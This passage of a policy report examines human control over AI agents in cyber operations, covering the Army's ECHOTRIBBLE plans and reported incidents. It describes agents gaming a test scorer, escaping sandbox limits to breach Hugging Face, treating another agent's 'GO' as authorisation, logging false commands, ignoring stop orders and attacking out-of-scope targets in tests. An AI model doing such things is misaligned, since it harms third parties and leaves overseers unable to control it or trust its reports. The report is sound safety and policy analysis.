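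Scale also limits how much a handler can approve. Suppose an agent takes a step every ten seconds and a careful reviewer needs two minutes to check one. A single agent then needs twelve reviewers, and fifty agents need 600, which is more than any command would assign. But if the handler approves only the target and the effect, fifty operations require a hundred decisions, and three people could spend an hour on each decision and finish within a week. Handlers can therefore keep approving targets and effects long after there are too many operations to approve every step. That would change if a state ran thousands of operations at once, which agents might make possible.

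Many military networks are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to the outside, so an agent carried into one cannot ask its handler for approval. The handler must either make each decision beforehand, as Stuxnet's makers largely did, or leave it to the agent. A state that knows less about its target than Stuxnet's makers did has more reason to send an agent that can make its own decisions.

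Messages between an agent and its handler can also expose the operator. Defenders may record them in transit, and they can help investigators trace the attack to the operator, as the attackers' infrastructure did in Poland. An operator that wants to stay unidentified would therefore prefer its agent to send fewer messages. But the handler relies on messages to learn what the agent is doing and to order it to stop, so reducing them makes the attack harder to attribute but the agent harder to control. More staff, more time and a better connection would not remove this trade-off.

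Fear of exposure has also led a government to require more approval. After Stuxnet came to light, President Barack Obama signed a classified order that required high-level White House meetings before US Cyber Command could attack, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Officials at such meetings approve a whole operation before launch, and they can still leave every decision inside the enemy network to an agent, as long as they understand what they are delegating.

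### When approval becomes nominal

Approval gives control only if the reviewer has the time and the information to refuse. The agent in the calculation above produces 360 steps an hour. One person approving all of them would have ten seconds for each, but a careful check takes two minutes. The records will still list 360 human approvals, even though the reviewer didn't have time to check every step carefully.

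Reducing the number of approvals solves only part of the problem, because the reviewer usually learns about the situation from the agent. Suppose the agent reports that the scheduling database is on a military server and recommends deleting it. The report is true, but it leaves out that the field hospitals order blood through the same database. Even a reviewer with plenty of time would have no reason to object. According to an article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, AI systems in general partly determine what people decide by ranking, framing and narrowing the information they see.

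Commanders relied on such summaries before agents came along. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Edward Cardon, a former head of Army Cyber Command, praised software that sorted an operation's risks into categories, because it gave him "a pretty good level of confidence". His confidence may have been justified, but it depended on how somebody had designed the categories.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies also expects people to question a system less as it keeps performing well. Suppose an agent is right 499 times out of 500 and a reviewer checks 30 proposals an hour. The reviewer would see a bad proposal about once every two working days, after approving hundreds of good ones. A low refusal rate can't show whether the reviewer is still paying attention, because it could result from either a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. A command could test this by adding known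 bad proposals to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

According to the institute, as a system gains autonomy, human authority moves from the moment of action to earlier work on its design, programming and authorisation. Several groups then share that authority, and it becomes less clear who caused a given result. In the depot operation, the person who wrote "delete nothing" into the agent's limits may have had more influence than the officer who approved the launch. Anyone assessing how much control a military has over its agents should therefore ask to see the limits and the tests as well as the approval procedure.

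### ECHOTRIBBLE

Documents that the US Army circulated to potential contractors describe what it would like an agent to do with little supervision. The Intercept, an American investigative outlet, reported on 19 October 2026 that the documents concern a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which conducts the Army's offensive and defensive cyber operations, runs the programme with the Army's cyber technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia.

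The government had already made part of the plan public in July, when it asked companies for proposals for a tool that could move through infrastructure on its own and identify and "neutralize" threats or targets, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). CFIC's project page adds that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in air-gapped systems. In a question-and-answer paper for contractors, which is among The Intercept's documents, the Army names offensive missions as the main focus. Without that statement, the public requirements could be read as describing a program that hunts intruders in the Army's own networks. The paper defines neutralising a target as disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it, which covers both a recoverable denial of service and permanent data corruption.

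The Army also asks for "Self-Directed Behavior", according to the same documents, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. Operators would preset triggers that determine what the agents attack and where. The agents would copy themselves to other devices, report back as little as possible, conceal the messages they had to send, and delete themselves when finished, ideally before the victim noticed.

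Judged by the six decisions, this is delegated self-direction. The handler would set the goal and use the triggers to describe the target in advance, but the agent would have to judge whether a machine it found fitted the description. The agent would also choose the route and delete itself at the end. It is unclear from the published accounts how it would know that it had finished, or who would choose between disabling a target temporarily and deleting it permanently. That last choice matters a great deal to the people who rely on the target.

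Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, raised the risk of damage along the way to a target. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he told The Intercept. In his example, an adversary stages its operations from an American water utility, and the agent takes the utility down on its way through. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, was more concerned with judgment. He argued that armies can trust a 19-year-old marine with live ammunition because the marine knows enough about the world to sense when not to act, and that the AI now available to the public does not.

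Both men were commenting on requirements, since nobody outside the programme has seen a working tool and there may not be one. A firm limit on which networks the agent may enter would partly address Anderson's worry but help less with Marcellino's, because judgment matters most in situations the limits don't cover. Help Net Security reports that ARCYBER did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

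Self-deletion can make an agent safer, since an agent that reliably deletes itself cannot go on spreading. But it also destroys evidence that the agent's own side would want. DefenseScoop reported that the Army, in a separate solicitation for defensive agents, asked for an automated record of every action the agents take. If an ECHOTRIBBLE agent deleted itself after sending back a few short messages, its commanders might be unable to establish which networks it had passed through or what it had damaged there.

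The Army has chosen a bid but had not announced a contract by 20 October. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented theirs to an assessment team between 6 and 8 October, and the team picked one on 8 October. CFIC has not named the company but says a contract will follow. Slides from a June event for contractors listed delivery of a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. A company chosen in October would have closer to six weeks. Either the date will slip to the spring, or the Army expects the winner to have most of the tool built already.

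### Army Cyber Command's account of its own practice

ARCYBER describes much closer control over the agents it already uses. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, eight to ten soldiers and civilians who build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. By August agents were searching the Army's part of the Defense Department's network every day, and some had acted as the attacker in tests of its defences. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said then that humans were responsible for all risk and that he had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. He called the balance a "delicate dance" because the agents move so much faster than people.

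Eubank was just as firm on 12 October, a week before The Intercept's report. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying: "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop." Like a soldier, an agent has to qualify for its role before it receives a mission. It first works in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and people check its output and retrain it if necessary before it moves to the next task. None of the agents "have strayed to this point", Eubank said in DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

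These statements are consistent with the plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, because Eubank was describing present practice and the contractor documents describe a future tool. He also said that the arrangement is temporary. His staff decide daily and weekly what agents may do alone, and he wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The command had once planned to move more slowly. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes its earlier roadmap, which ran from AI that assists people to semi-autonomous agents by 2033.

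It is sensible to extend autonomy as agents prove themselves, provided they do so in conditions like those they will face. In its own network, ARCYBER knows the layout, can watch every machine and can switch an agent off. Inside an enemy's network it may have none of these advantages, and ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to minimise contact with home. Six months without a stray agent in the Army's own systems is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about operations elsewhere. The report of those six months also comes from the commander whose programme is under discussion. Eubank listed attacking networks among the missions that agents support but gave no example of an operation against an adversary.

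US Cyber Command, which directs the cyber forces of all the services, said in April 2026 that it had ruled out full autonomy. How much this excludes depends on what "full" means. If a fully autonomous agent is one that sets its own goals, the statement excludes something hardly any commander would want, and it allows ECHOTRIBBLE, since people would supply the goal and the triggers. If it is one that acts without human approval of every target and effect, somebody would have to approve both before an agent entered an air-gapped network to work silently. It would be much easier to hold the command to a commitment that named the decisions reserved for people.

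### Turning an agent

A handler can also lose these decisions to an outsider. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has compared this danger to the old counterintelligence problem of a spy turned by the other side. The spy keeps reporting to the original service, which still trusts the reports, while its opponent decides what the spy does.

Something similar can happen to an AI agent because it bases each step partly on what it reads, and an enemy can plant false information in its own network. The depot's defenders might label an unused database as the schedule. The agent would lock it and report success, and the lorries would leave on time. The defenders might also leave a note saying that the schedule had moved to another server, which belongs to a port in a neutral country. If the agent attacked the port, the defenders would have chosen its target. An adversary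 could also tamper with the agent before its launch or take over the channel through which the handler sends orders.

An agent that attacked the port might have been following its instructions as well as it could on false information, but to its handler it would seem to have acted on its own, without authorisation. The neutral country would know at most whose agent had attacked it.

The comparison with spies describes the handler's position better than the agent's. A person who changes sides for money, out of fear or from conviction usually does so gradually and knowingly, but a planted record could redirect an AI agent in one step without changing its goal. A trick that works on one AI agent may also work on every copy of it, whereas an opponent who turns a spy gains only that spy. However, the handler can test an agent against thousands of staged deceptions before deploying it, which no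 intelligence service can do with a person.

Intelligence services guard against turned spies by checking their reports against independent sources, limiting what each one knows, and questioning them when they return. A handler can take over the first two precautions. It could look at satellite pictures to see whether the lorries had stopped, and it could tell the agent nothing about the river crossing. Questioning is impossible if the agent has deleted itself, and an agent that rarely reports gives its handler few chances to notice that something is wrong. (It also gives the adversary fewer messages to intercept or forge, so silence is not all loss.)

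US Army officials have considered both the uses and the risks of defensive agents. At an exercise in April 2026, government and industry participants worked through an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific to see how agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). In August Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked how it might use "agentic deception agents" in defence, according to AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications specialists. An Army official named Sok worried about the Army's own defensive agents, which work where the Army can watch them. DefenseScoop reported his warning to industry that if these agents are vulnerable and adversaries attack them, "now we're exposed".

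## What have AI agents done so far, with orders and without them?

General Eubank's statement that no Army agent has strayed covers a few months of work inside the Army's own network. Companies, security researchers and governments have published accounts of agents in other people's networks. In some cases, a spy or a criminal had sent the agent. In others, agents that an AI company was testing broke into real systems that nobody had told them to enter. Most of these cases ended in theft or unauthorised access, and none is a confirmed act of sabotage by a state.

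### GTG-1002 and the 90 percent figure

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, was using the tool to spy. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

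People chose the targets and decided how much data to take. They also approved the most important moves, such as going from studying a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. The agents did most of the work between those decisions, including mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting the stolen data by value.

Press accounts tended to stress the agents' part. Underhill (2025), in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, described an operation "orchestrated primarily by autonomous AI agents". Critics object, with good reason, that an agent's share of the work does not measure its autonomy. In the handler-directed version of the depot operation, the agent might have taken several thousand steps, which would be over 99 percent of the work counted by steps. The handler made only a handful of decisions,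 but they included the target, the effect and the timing. GTG-1002's operators had much the same role.

The percentage is also hard to check. Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do and could count the agents' work fairly well. It had a much poorer view of what the hackers did by hand or with other tools, so it had to estimate the total amount of work.

The figure is more useful as a measure of labour. If a group needs its experts for five decisions instead of every command, the same people can run many more operations, which is the change Sulmeyer expects. But somebody still had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret. Such a mistake wastes some of a spy's time, but a commander who believed a false report that the depot's database was down might send troops across the river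 against an enemy with plenty of ammunition.

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies, as Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reported. The hacker used the tool to break into networks, decide which data to take and write the demands. In terms of the six decisions, the hacker let the tool decide part of the effect. The operators of GTG-1002, the later state-sponsored campaign, kept the choice of data for themselves, although their campaign got far more attention for its autonomy.

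### The intrusions in Taiwan

In August 2026 Dream, an Israeli security company, described a four-day campaign in early July against a government in the Asia-Pacific region. Up to eight agents worked in parallel. They mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*. The attackers then targeted the country's nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some government suppliers.

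Dream would not name the country, but a person with knowledge of the incident told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan. Dream also did not blame a particular group or state. It thought a link to China was highly probable because the operators wrote to each other in the simplified Chinese script used on the mainland. Many people outside the Chinese government also use that script, so it is some evidence of where the operators came from but very little evidence of who employed them.

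Dream found that the attackers' system of AI agents ranked possible ways to break in, changed the ranking as it learned more, and assigned another agent to find an alternative when one attempt failed. Dream studied the system's own records, which were in an archive of 1,395 files found online. It did not watch the operation and could not tell which AI model the attackers had used.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed part of this the day after the story broke. It said it had detected AI-assisted attacks from overseas on government agencies in July and that the agencies had "handled" them, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes the ministry describing a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional operations with AI agents. In the same article, Kenny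 Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, calls the campaign what is believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government.

The two descriptions cannot both be fully accurate. If the hackers did some of the work by conventional means, agents did not run the whole operation. The ministry had access to the victims' systems and Dream had the attackers' files, so each may have seen a part that the other missed. We can safely conclude that agents took part in real intrusions into a government's networks and chose at least some of their own route. The claim that they operated from start to finish without human steering rests on the account of one vendor, which would benefit from having found the first such case.

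The harm that Dream and the ministry describe is theft and unauthorised access. The choice of energy companies as targets is still worrying, because an intruder could later use that access for sabotage. The intruders in Poland had been inside a heating plant's network for months before anyone tried to wipe it.

### Over 1,200 websites for about $5,000

The clearest view of a criminal's agents at work comes from Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. Starting around 2 October 2026, he found about two dozen copies of Cairn, a freely available program for running AI agents, that hackers had left exposed on the internet. This let him watch the hackers work. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, Satter's Reuters report of 19 October, describes the most prolific of them, a Chinese-speaking hacker who began on 25 September.

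The hacker chose the kind of victim, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents did nearly everything else. In about three weeks they tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and got into over 100, usually after about 23 hours of work on each. Fagerland estimated that this cost $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in.

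The agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, so they searched public records for other systems connected with the company. They found one and got into it after hours of trial and error. Here, real agents made the route decision described in the depot example.

The reported harm is small so far. The farm-equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hack had hit a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a website that an outside vendor ran for it. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. The likely aim was to keep access to shopping and payment systems for later theft, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*.

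This case is stronger evidence than a vendor's summary usually is, because Reuters reviewed the hacker's activity directly, identified victims from it and got responses from several of them. It is also another case in which we can't infer much about who made the decisions from who did the work. The hacker did almost none of the work but still chose the goal, the type of target and the effect.

### Google's two reports

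In September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The group's quarterly report on how hackers use AI did describe a suspected criminal who had used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours, taking thousands from third parties. The agents worked from the servers of a company the criminal had already broken into, so that company would have appeared to other victims to be the attacker.

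On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the company's analysts had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that turned newly published security fixes into attacks on websites that had not yet installed them. Nobody had to approve an attack or write any of the code. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that the server held data stolen from victims, that its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, and that comments in Russian described the system as a pilot.

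In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, called the case the first example her team had identified of hackers using AI to automate everything from finding the flaw to gaining access. Those steps make up the first of the four stages of an operation. The server also held tools for later stages, but Google's claim that no human was involved applies to finding and attacking flaws. The person who set up the system still decided its purpose.

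Other hackers are using agents that somebody else built. On 13 November the FBI warned that various hackers had used one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). This fits the finding by Sperisen and colleagues that AI has put offensive tools within reach of novices.

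These agents have weaknesses that matter more to a saboteur than to a thief. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", and they leave traces that make them easier to catch. A thief can take the data and leave the same day, but a state that wants to wait inside a network until a crisis must go undetected for months. AI also produces a lot that does not work. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared online and failed when security researchers tried them. Google expects agents to become stealthier, which is plausible, though it also sells defences against them.

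Google found that suspected Chinese espionage groups were among those experimenting with agents, and one group with links to China was building its own system, probably for spying. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an advantage in long, targeted operations. That advantage may explain why the most automated cases involve ordinary websites, since states can already do the harder work with people and have more to lose if an agent makes a mistake.

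Google's investigators also handled cases in 2026 in which intruders ran AI models at their victims' expense. The worst of these cost the victim up to $1 million. Criminals can therefore get computing power without paying for it, as an escaped agent would need to do. In one case, somebody revoked the stolen access after about 24 hours. People carried out these thefts, but an agent that stole computing power could lose it in the same way.

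### The breach of Hugging Face

In the largest known case of AI agents acting without orders, hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents in July 2026 to measure how well several models could attack software. It used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym and left off many of the safeguards it puts on its public products, to see what the models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access.

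OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May, when agents found they could leave each other notes in a shared internal system. They also found a way to reach the internet. By 4 July they were using the system so heavily that it went down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed. The team did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating, although other staff had noticed some of the activity in late May.

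On 8 July an agent that had concluded that its task had no legitimate solution started a new message board. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigated together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in a week. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between 11 and 13 July.

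The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained some private data along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

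#### Who knew

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the company's own agents, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

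For a week, then, the operator could have honestly denied the attack. Governments often deny cyber operations, and their rivals seldom believe them. Here the victim, a company, accepted the explanation, and its chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. California's attorney general nevertheless sued OpenAI over the incident in November, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, accusing it of inadequate safeguards, an accusation OpenAI disputes.

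OpenAI could still shut the agents down, and it began stopping the tests once it understood what was happening. But for eleven days after the new message board appeared, nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents needed to be stopped.

#### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to get a good score when they attacked Hugging Face. No one had asked them to attack it, and nothing in the investigations suggests that harm was their goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

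Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it within about four hours. They had also read about the test online and worried that its automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

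They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they feared. Hundreds of agents spent days breaking into another company for no gain in score. The case shows that knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its behaviour. Even a reviewer who knew the goal and knew that the agents were inclined to cheat would have had no reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face, because it followed from a false belief that the agents had picked up along the way.

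OpenAI thinks training contributed, because training rewards agents for completing tasks. In one training run that led to the main model, agents tried increasingly often to look around in forbidden places, and these attempts sometimes earned a reward. The agents also rarely gave up, a trait that military planners usually value. When a task seemed impossible, some of them tried riskier and riskier methods.

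#### A go-ahead from another agent

Transcripts published in August show that at least some of the agents understood what they were doing, which had been unclear in July. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, but carried on for the sake of the goal. Another concluded that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as the authorisation it lacked.

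Requiring an agent to wait for approval is a safeguard only if the agent rejects approval from anyone without the authority to give it. OpenAI admits that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. A military that runs many agents would face the same problem.

Other agents refused, and some called the activity unethical and left. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. They had a decent reason, but they too sabotaged other agents' work without orders. All these agents ran on one of a few models, and most ran on the same one, so copies of a model can reach opposite conclusions about whether an act is allowed. A test in which one copy behaved well is therefore less reassuring to a commander.

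The agents also tampered with records. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent made the record show one command while it ran another. The cases they saw were obvious trials, and the agents were targeting the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a person who relied on those records to learn what an agent had done would also have been misled.

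#### How far the evidence goes

This is the best-documented case, because OpenAI, the victim and an outside team have all published accounts. The outside team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. But it looked at little beyond a single week, and it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI stresses that the test left out its normal protections. It says the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both claims about its own systems and with hindsight, but they are plausible, and they suggest that the public is unlikely to encounter this behaviour in an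 ordinary product.

Safeguards are less reassuring in the case of sabotage, because a state that wants an agent to attack networks has to remove the ones that prevent it from doing so. The state could still monitor the agent's reasoning, but only where the agent can transmit it back, and the Army wants its ECHOTRIBBLE agents to report as little as possible. An agent tested with its safeguards off may therefore resemble a military agent more closely than it resembles anything OpenAI sells.

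### Other tests that went beyond their limits

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The tests were misconfigured, and such mistakes are probably a more common cause of these incidents than a conspiracy of 1,200 agents. A military handler who mistyped the limits on an agent could produce the same result without any misbehaviour by the agent.

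The three organisations learned that somebody had broken into them, but from inside their own networks they would not have been able to tell whether an agent had ignored its limits or its limits had been wrong. That difference matters a great deal to an engineer who has to fix the problem.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in one set of 122 runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about one in twelve. If a state launched 50 operations with agents that behaved like this, it should expect about four of them to include something nobody had allowed. The runs with unsanctioned actions averaged nearly two each, so an agent that has overstepped once may well do so again.

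AISI reported a more serious act in a second set of results in September 2026. In a complete simulation, with no real systems at risk, agents attacked targets outside the scope of their task, without being asked to, by first compromising software that those targets relied on. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 percent of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's filters against misuse for cyberattacks were switched off during the tests.

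AISI counted only the attacks that the agent completed, so a model could score low because it stayed within its task or because it tried to go beyond it and failed. Astra is a much stronger hacker than Sol, which probably explains some of the increase, so the result doesn't prove that Astra is nearly five times as disobedient. But if models become more capable while their inclination to overstep stays the same, the number of successful unauthorised attacks will still rise.

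Simulations can also mislead. An agent that suspects it is being tested may do things it would not do to a real hospital, or may behave better because it expects somebody to be watching. The breaches at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure show that agents do sometimes cross the same line when the systems are real.

### Has a state used an autonomous agent for sabotage?

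None of these cases is a confirmed example of state sabotage by an autonomous AI agent. GTG-1002 was espionage. The available evidence suggests that the intrusions in Taiwan were too, though no government has been publicly identified as their sponsor. The other attackers appear to have wanted money or access, and the AI companies and AISI were running tests. The closest case is still the attack on Poland's energy sector, in which AI seems to have helped write a wiper but not to have chosen any targets.

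Without being told to cause damage, AI agents have had a few effects that would count as sabotage if somebody had intended them. In July, OpenAI's agents knocked out one of its internal services by using it too heavily, which had the same effect as a denial-of-service attack. An agent built on OpenClaw, one of the two systems behind the Taiwan intrusions, wiped the inbox of Meta's director of AI alignment and ignored repeated commands to stop, according to Tom's Hardware. The damage was trivial by military standards, but a person who was present and objecting could not interrupt the agent in time.

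If a careful state used AI agents for sabotage, the published record would probably not show it. Dream found an archive that had turned up online, while NorForge and Google found servers that hackers had left exposed. GTG-1002 came to light because the group used a commercial model whose maker could see the requests. An intelligence service that ran its own model on its own, properly secured computers would avoid both kinds of exposure. Its victim might find wiped disks and be unable to tell whether an agent or a person had chosen them. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore decent evidence that agents have not yet carried out sabotage on a scale that everyone would notice, but weak evidence that no state has tried.

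The cases with orders show that agents can do much of the work of breaking in, but they show less about whether an agent could carry out sabotage on demand. The hacker with $5,000 got into about one site in twelve and could ignore the rest. A state that needs a particular depot to stop working by Wednesday evening cannot switch to an easier one. Once inside, its agent still has to find the right system, cause the right effect and stop.

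## Why do the effects of cyber sabotage spread, and can they be recalled?

Attackers were losing control of the effects of their programs long before they had AI agents. In the best-known cases, the program mostly worked as written, but the attackers had misjudged which machines and networks it would reach. An agent has to work in the same networks, so most of the same failures could happen with an agent.

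### Self-copying: the Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he meant to spread quietly and do no harm. Within a day it had infected thousands of computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. The usual estimate is a tenth of all computers then online, though nobody knew exactly how many were online.

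Before installing itself on a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris feared that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he had it install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often copies would contact the same machine. A computer contacted 70 times in an hour would gain about ten extra copies, each taking up processing time and contacting more machines. Many computers became too slow to use.

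Morris realised within hours that the worm was out of control. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 put the clean-up cost at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Within days of the outbreak, the Pentagon's research agency funded the first centre to coordinate responses to such incidents.

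### Shared software: NotPetya

In June 2017 hackers hid NotPetya, a wiper that copied itself, in an update to an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility. The main target was evidently Ukraine, but multinational companies often had their Ukrainian offices on the same network as the rest of the company. NotPetya crippled many companies, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It also reached Russian companies such as the oil producer Rosneft.

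The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, a worm released the month before, at more than $14 billion. They point out that neither program could adapt to what it found.

It is hard to say how much of NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine was a mistake. Some analysts have read the attack as a warning to anyone doing business in Ukraine, which would make part of that damage intentional. The infection at Rosneft, a Russian oil company, is hard to reconcile with that reading. Either way, the makers released a program they had no evident way to confine to one country.

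Shared software can spread damage even without a worm. In 2010, the security company McAfee sent out an antivirus update that wrongly flagged a core Windows file as a virus, causing customers' computers to restart repeatedly. To reach that many machines at once, a saboteur needs either a supplier's update channel or a rare kind of flaw in very common software. Such flaws are becoming rarer as the big software companies improve their security.

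### Shared suppliers: Viasat

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, as did homes and businesses across Europe and the operators of about 5,800 German wind turbines. The turbines kept generating power, but their operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

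The Viasat attack reached its victims through the supplier that sold them all their connection, so no malware had to copy itself from one victim to the next. Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacement modems. Ukrainian forces soon switched to other means of communication, so some civilians in countries that were not at war probably lost service for longer than the Ukrainian army did.

### Systems the attacker has not understood: Triton

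The Triton malware stayed inside one plant but still had an effect its makers had not intended. Between May and September 2017, hackers broke into a refinery in Saudi Arabia and installed Triton on the equipment that shuts the plant down in an emergency. They had designed it to disable this equipment while everything appeared normal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Instead, it caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut the plant down twice.

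The mistake was harmless because engineers design safety systems to shut down a plant when something goes wrong. Most computers have no such default, so if an attacker misunderstands a hospital's database, nothing in the database will make the mistake harmless.

The published evidence on Triton points to Russia, although some accounts attribute it to Iran, which had an obvious motive as Saudi Arabia's regional rival. In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute that it said was connected to the malware, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. The Treasury's sanctions office designated the institute for undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government (OFAC, 2020). An indictment unsealed in March 2022 charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The Treasury then blamed him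 for emergency shutdowns "on at least two occasions", according to CyberScoop.

In March 2022, Britain also sanctioned the institute over the attack. No court has tested the American charges, but the security company FireEye had already linked the intrusion to the same institute in 2018. The case against Iran seems to rest mainly on motive, though nobody has explained convincingly why a Russian institute would attack a Saudi refinery.

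### How small errors add up

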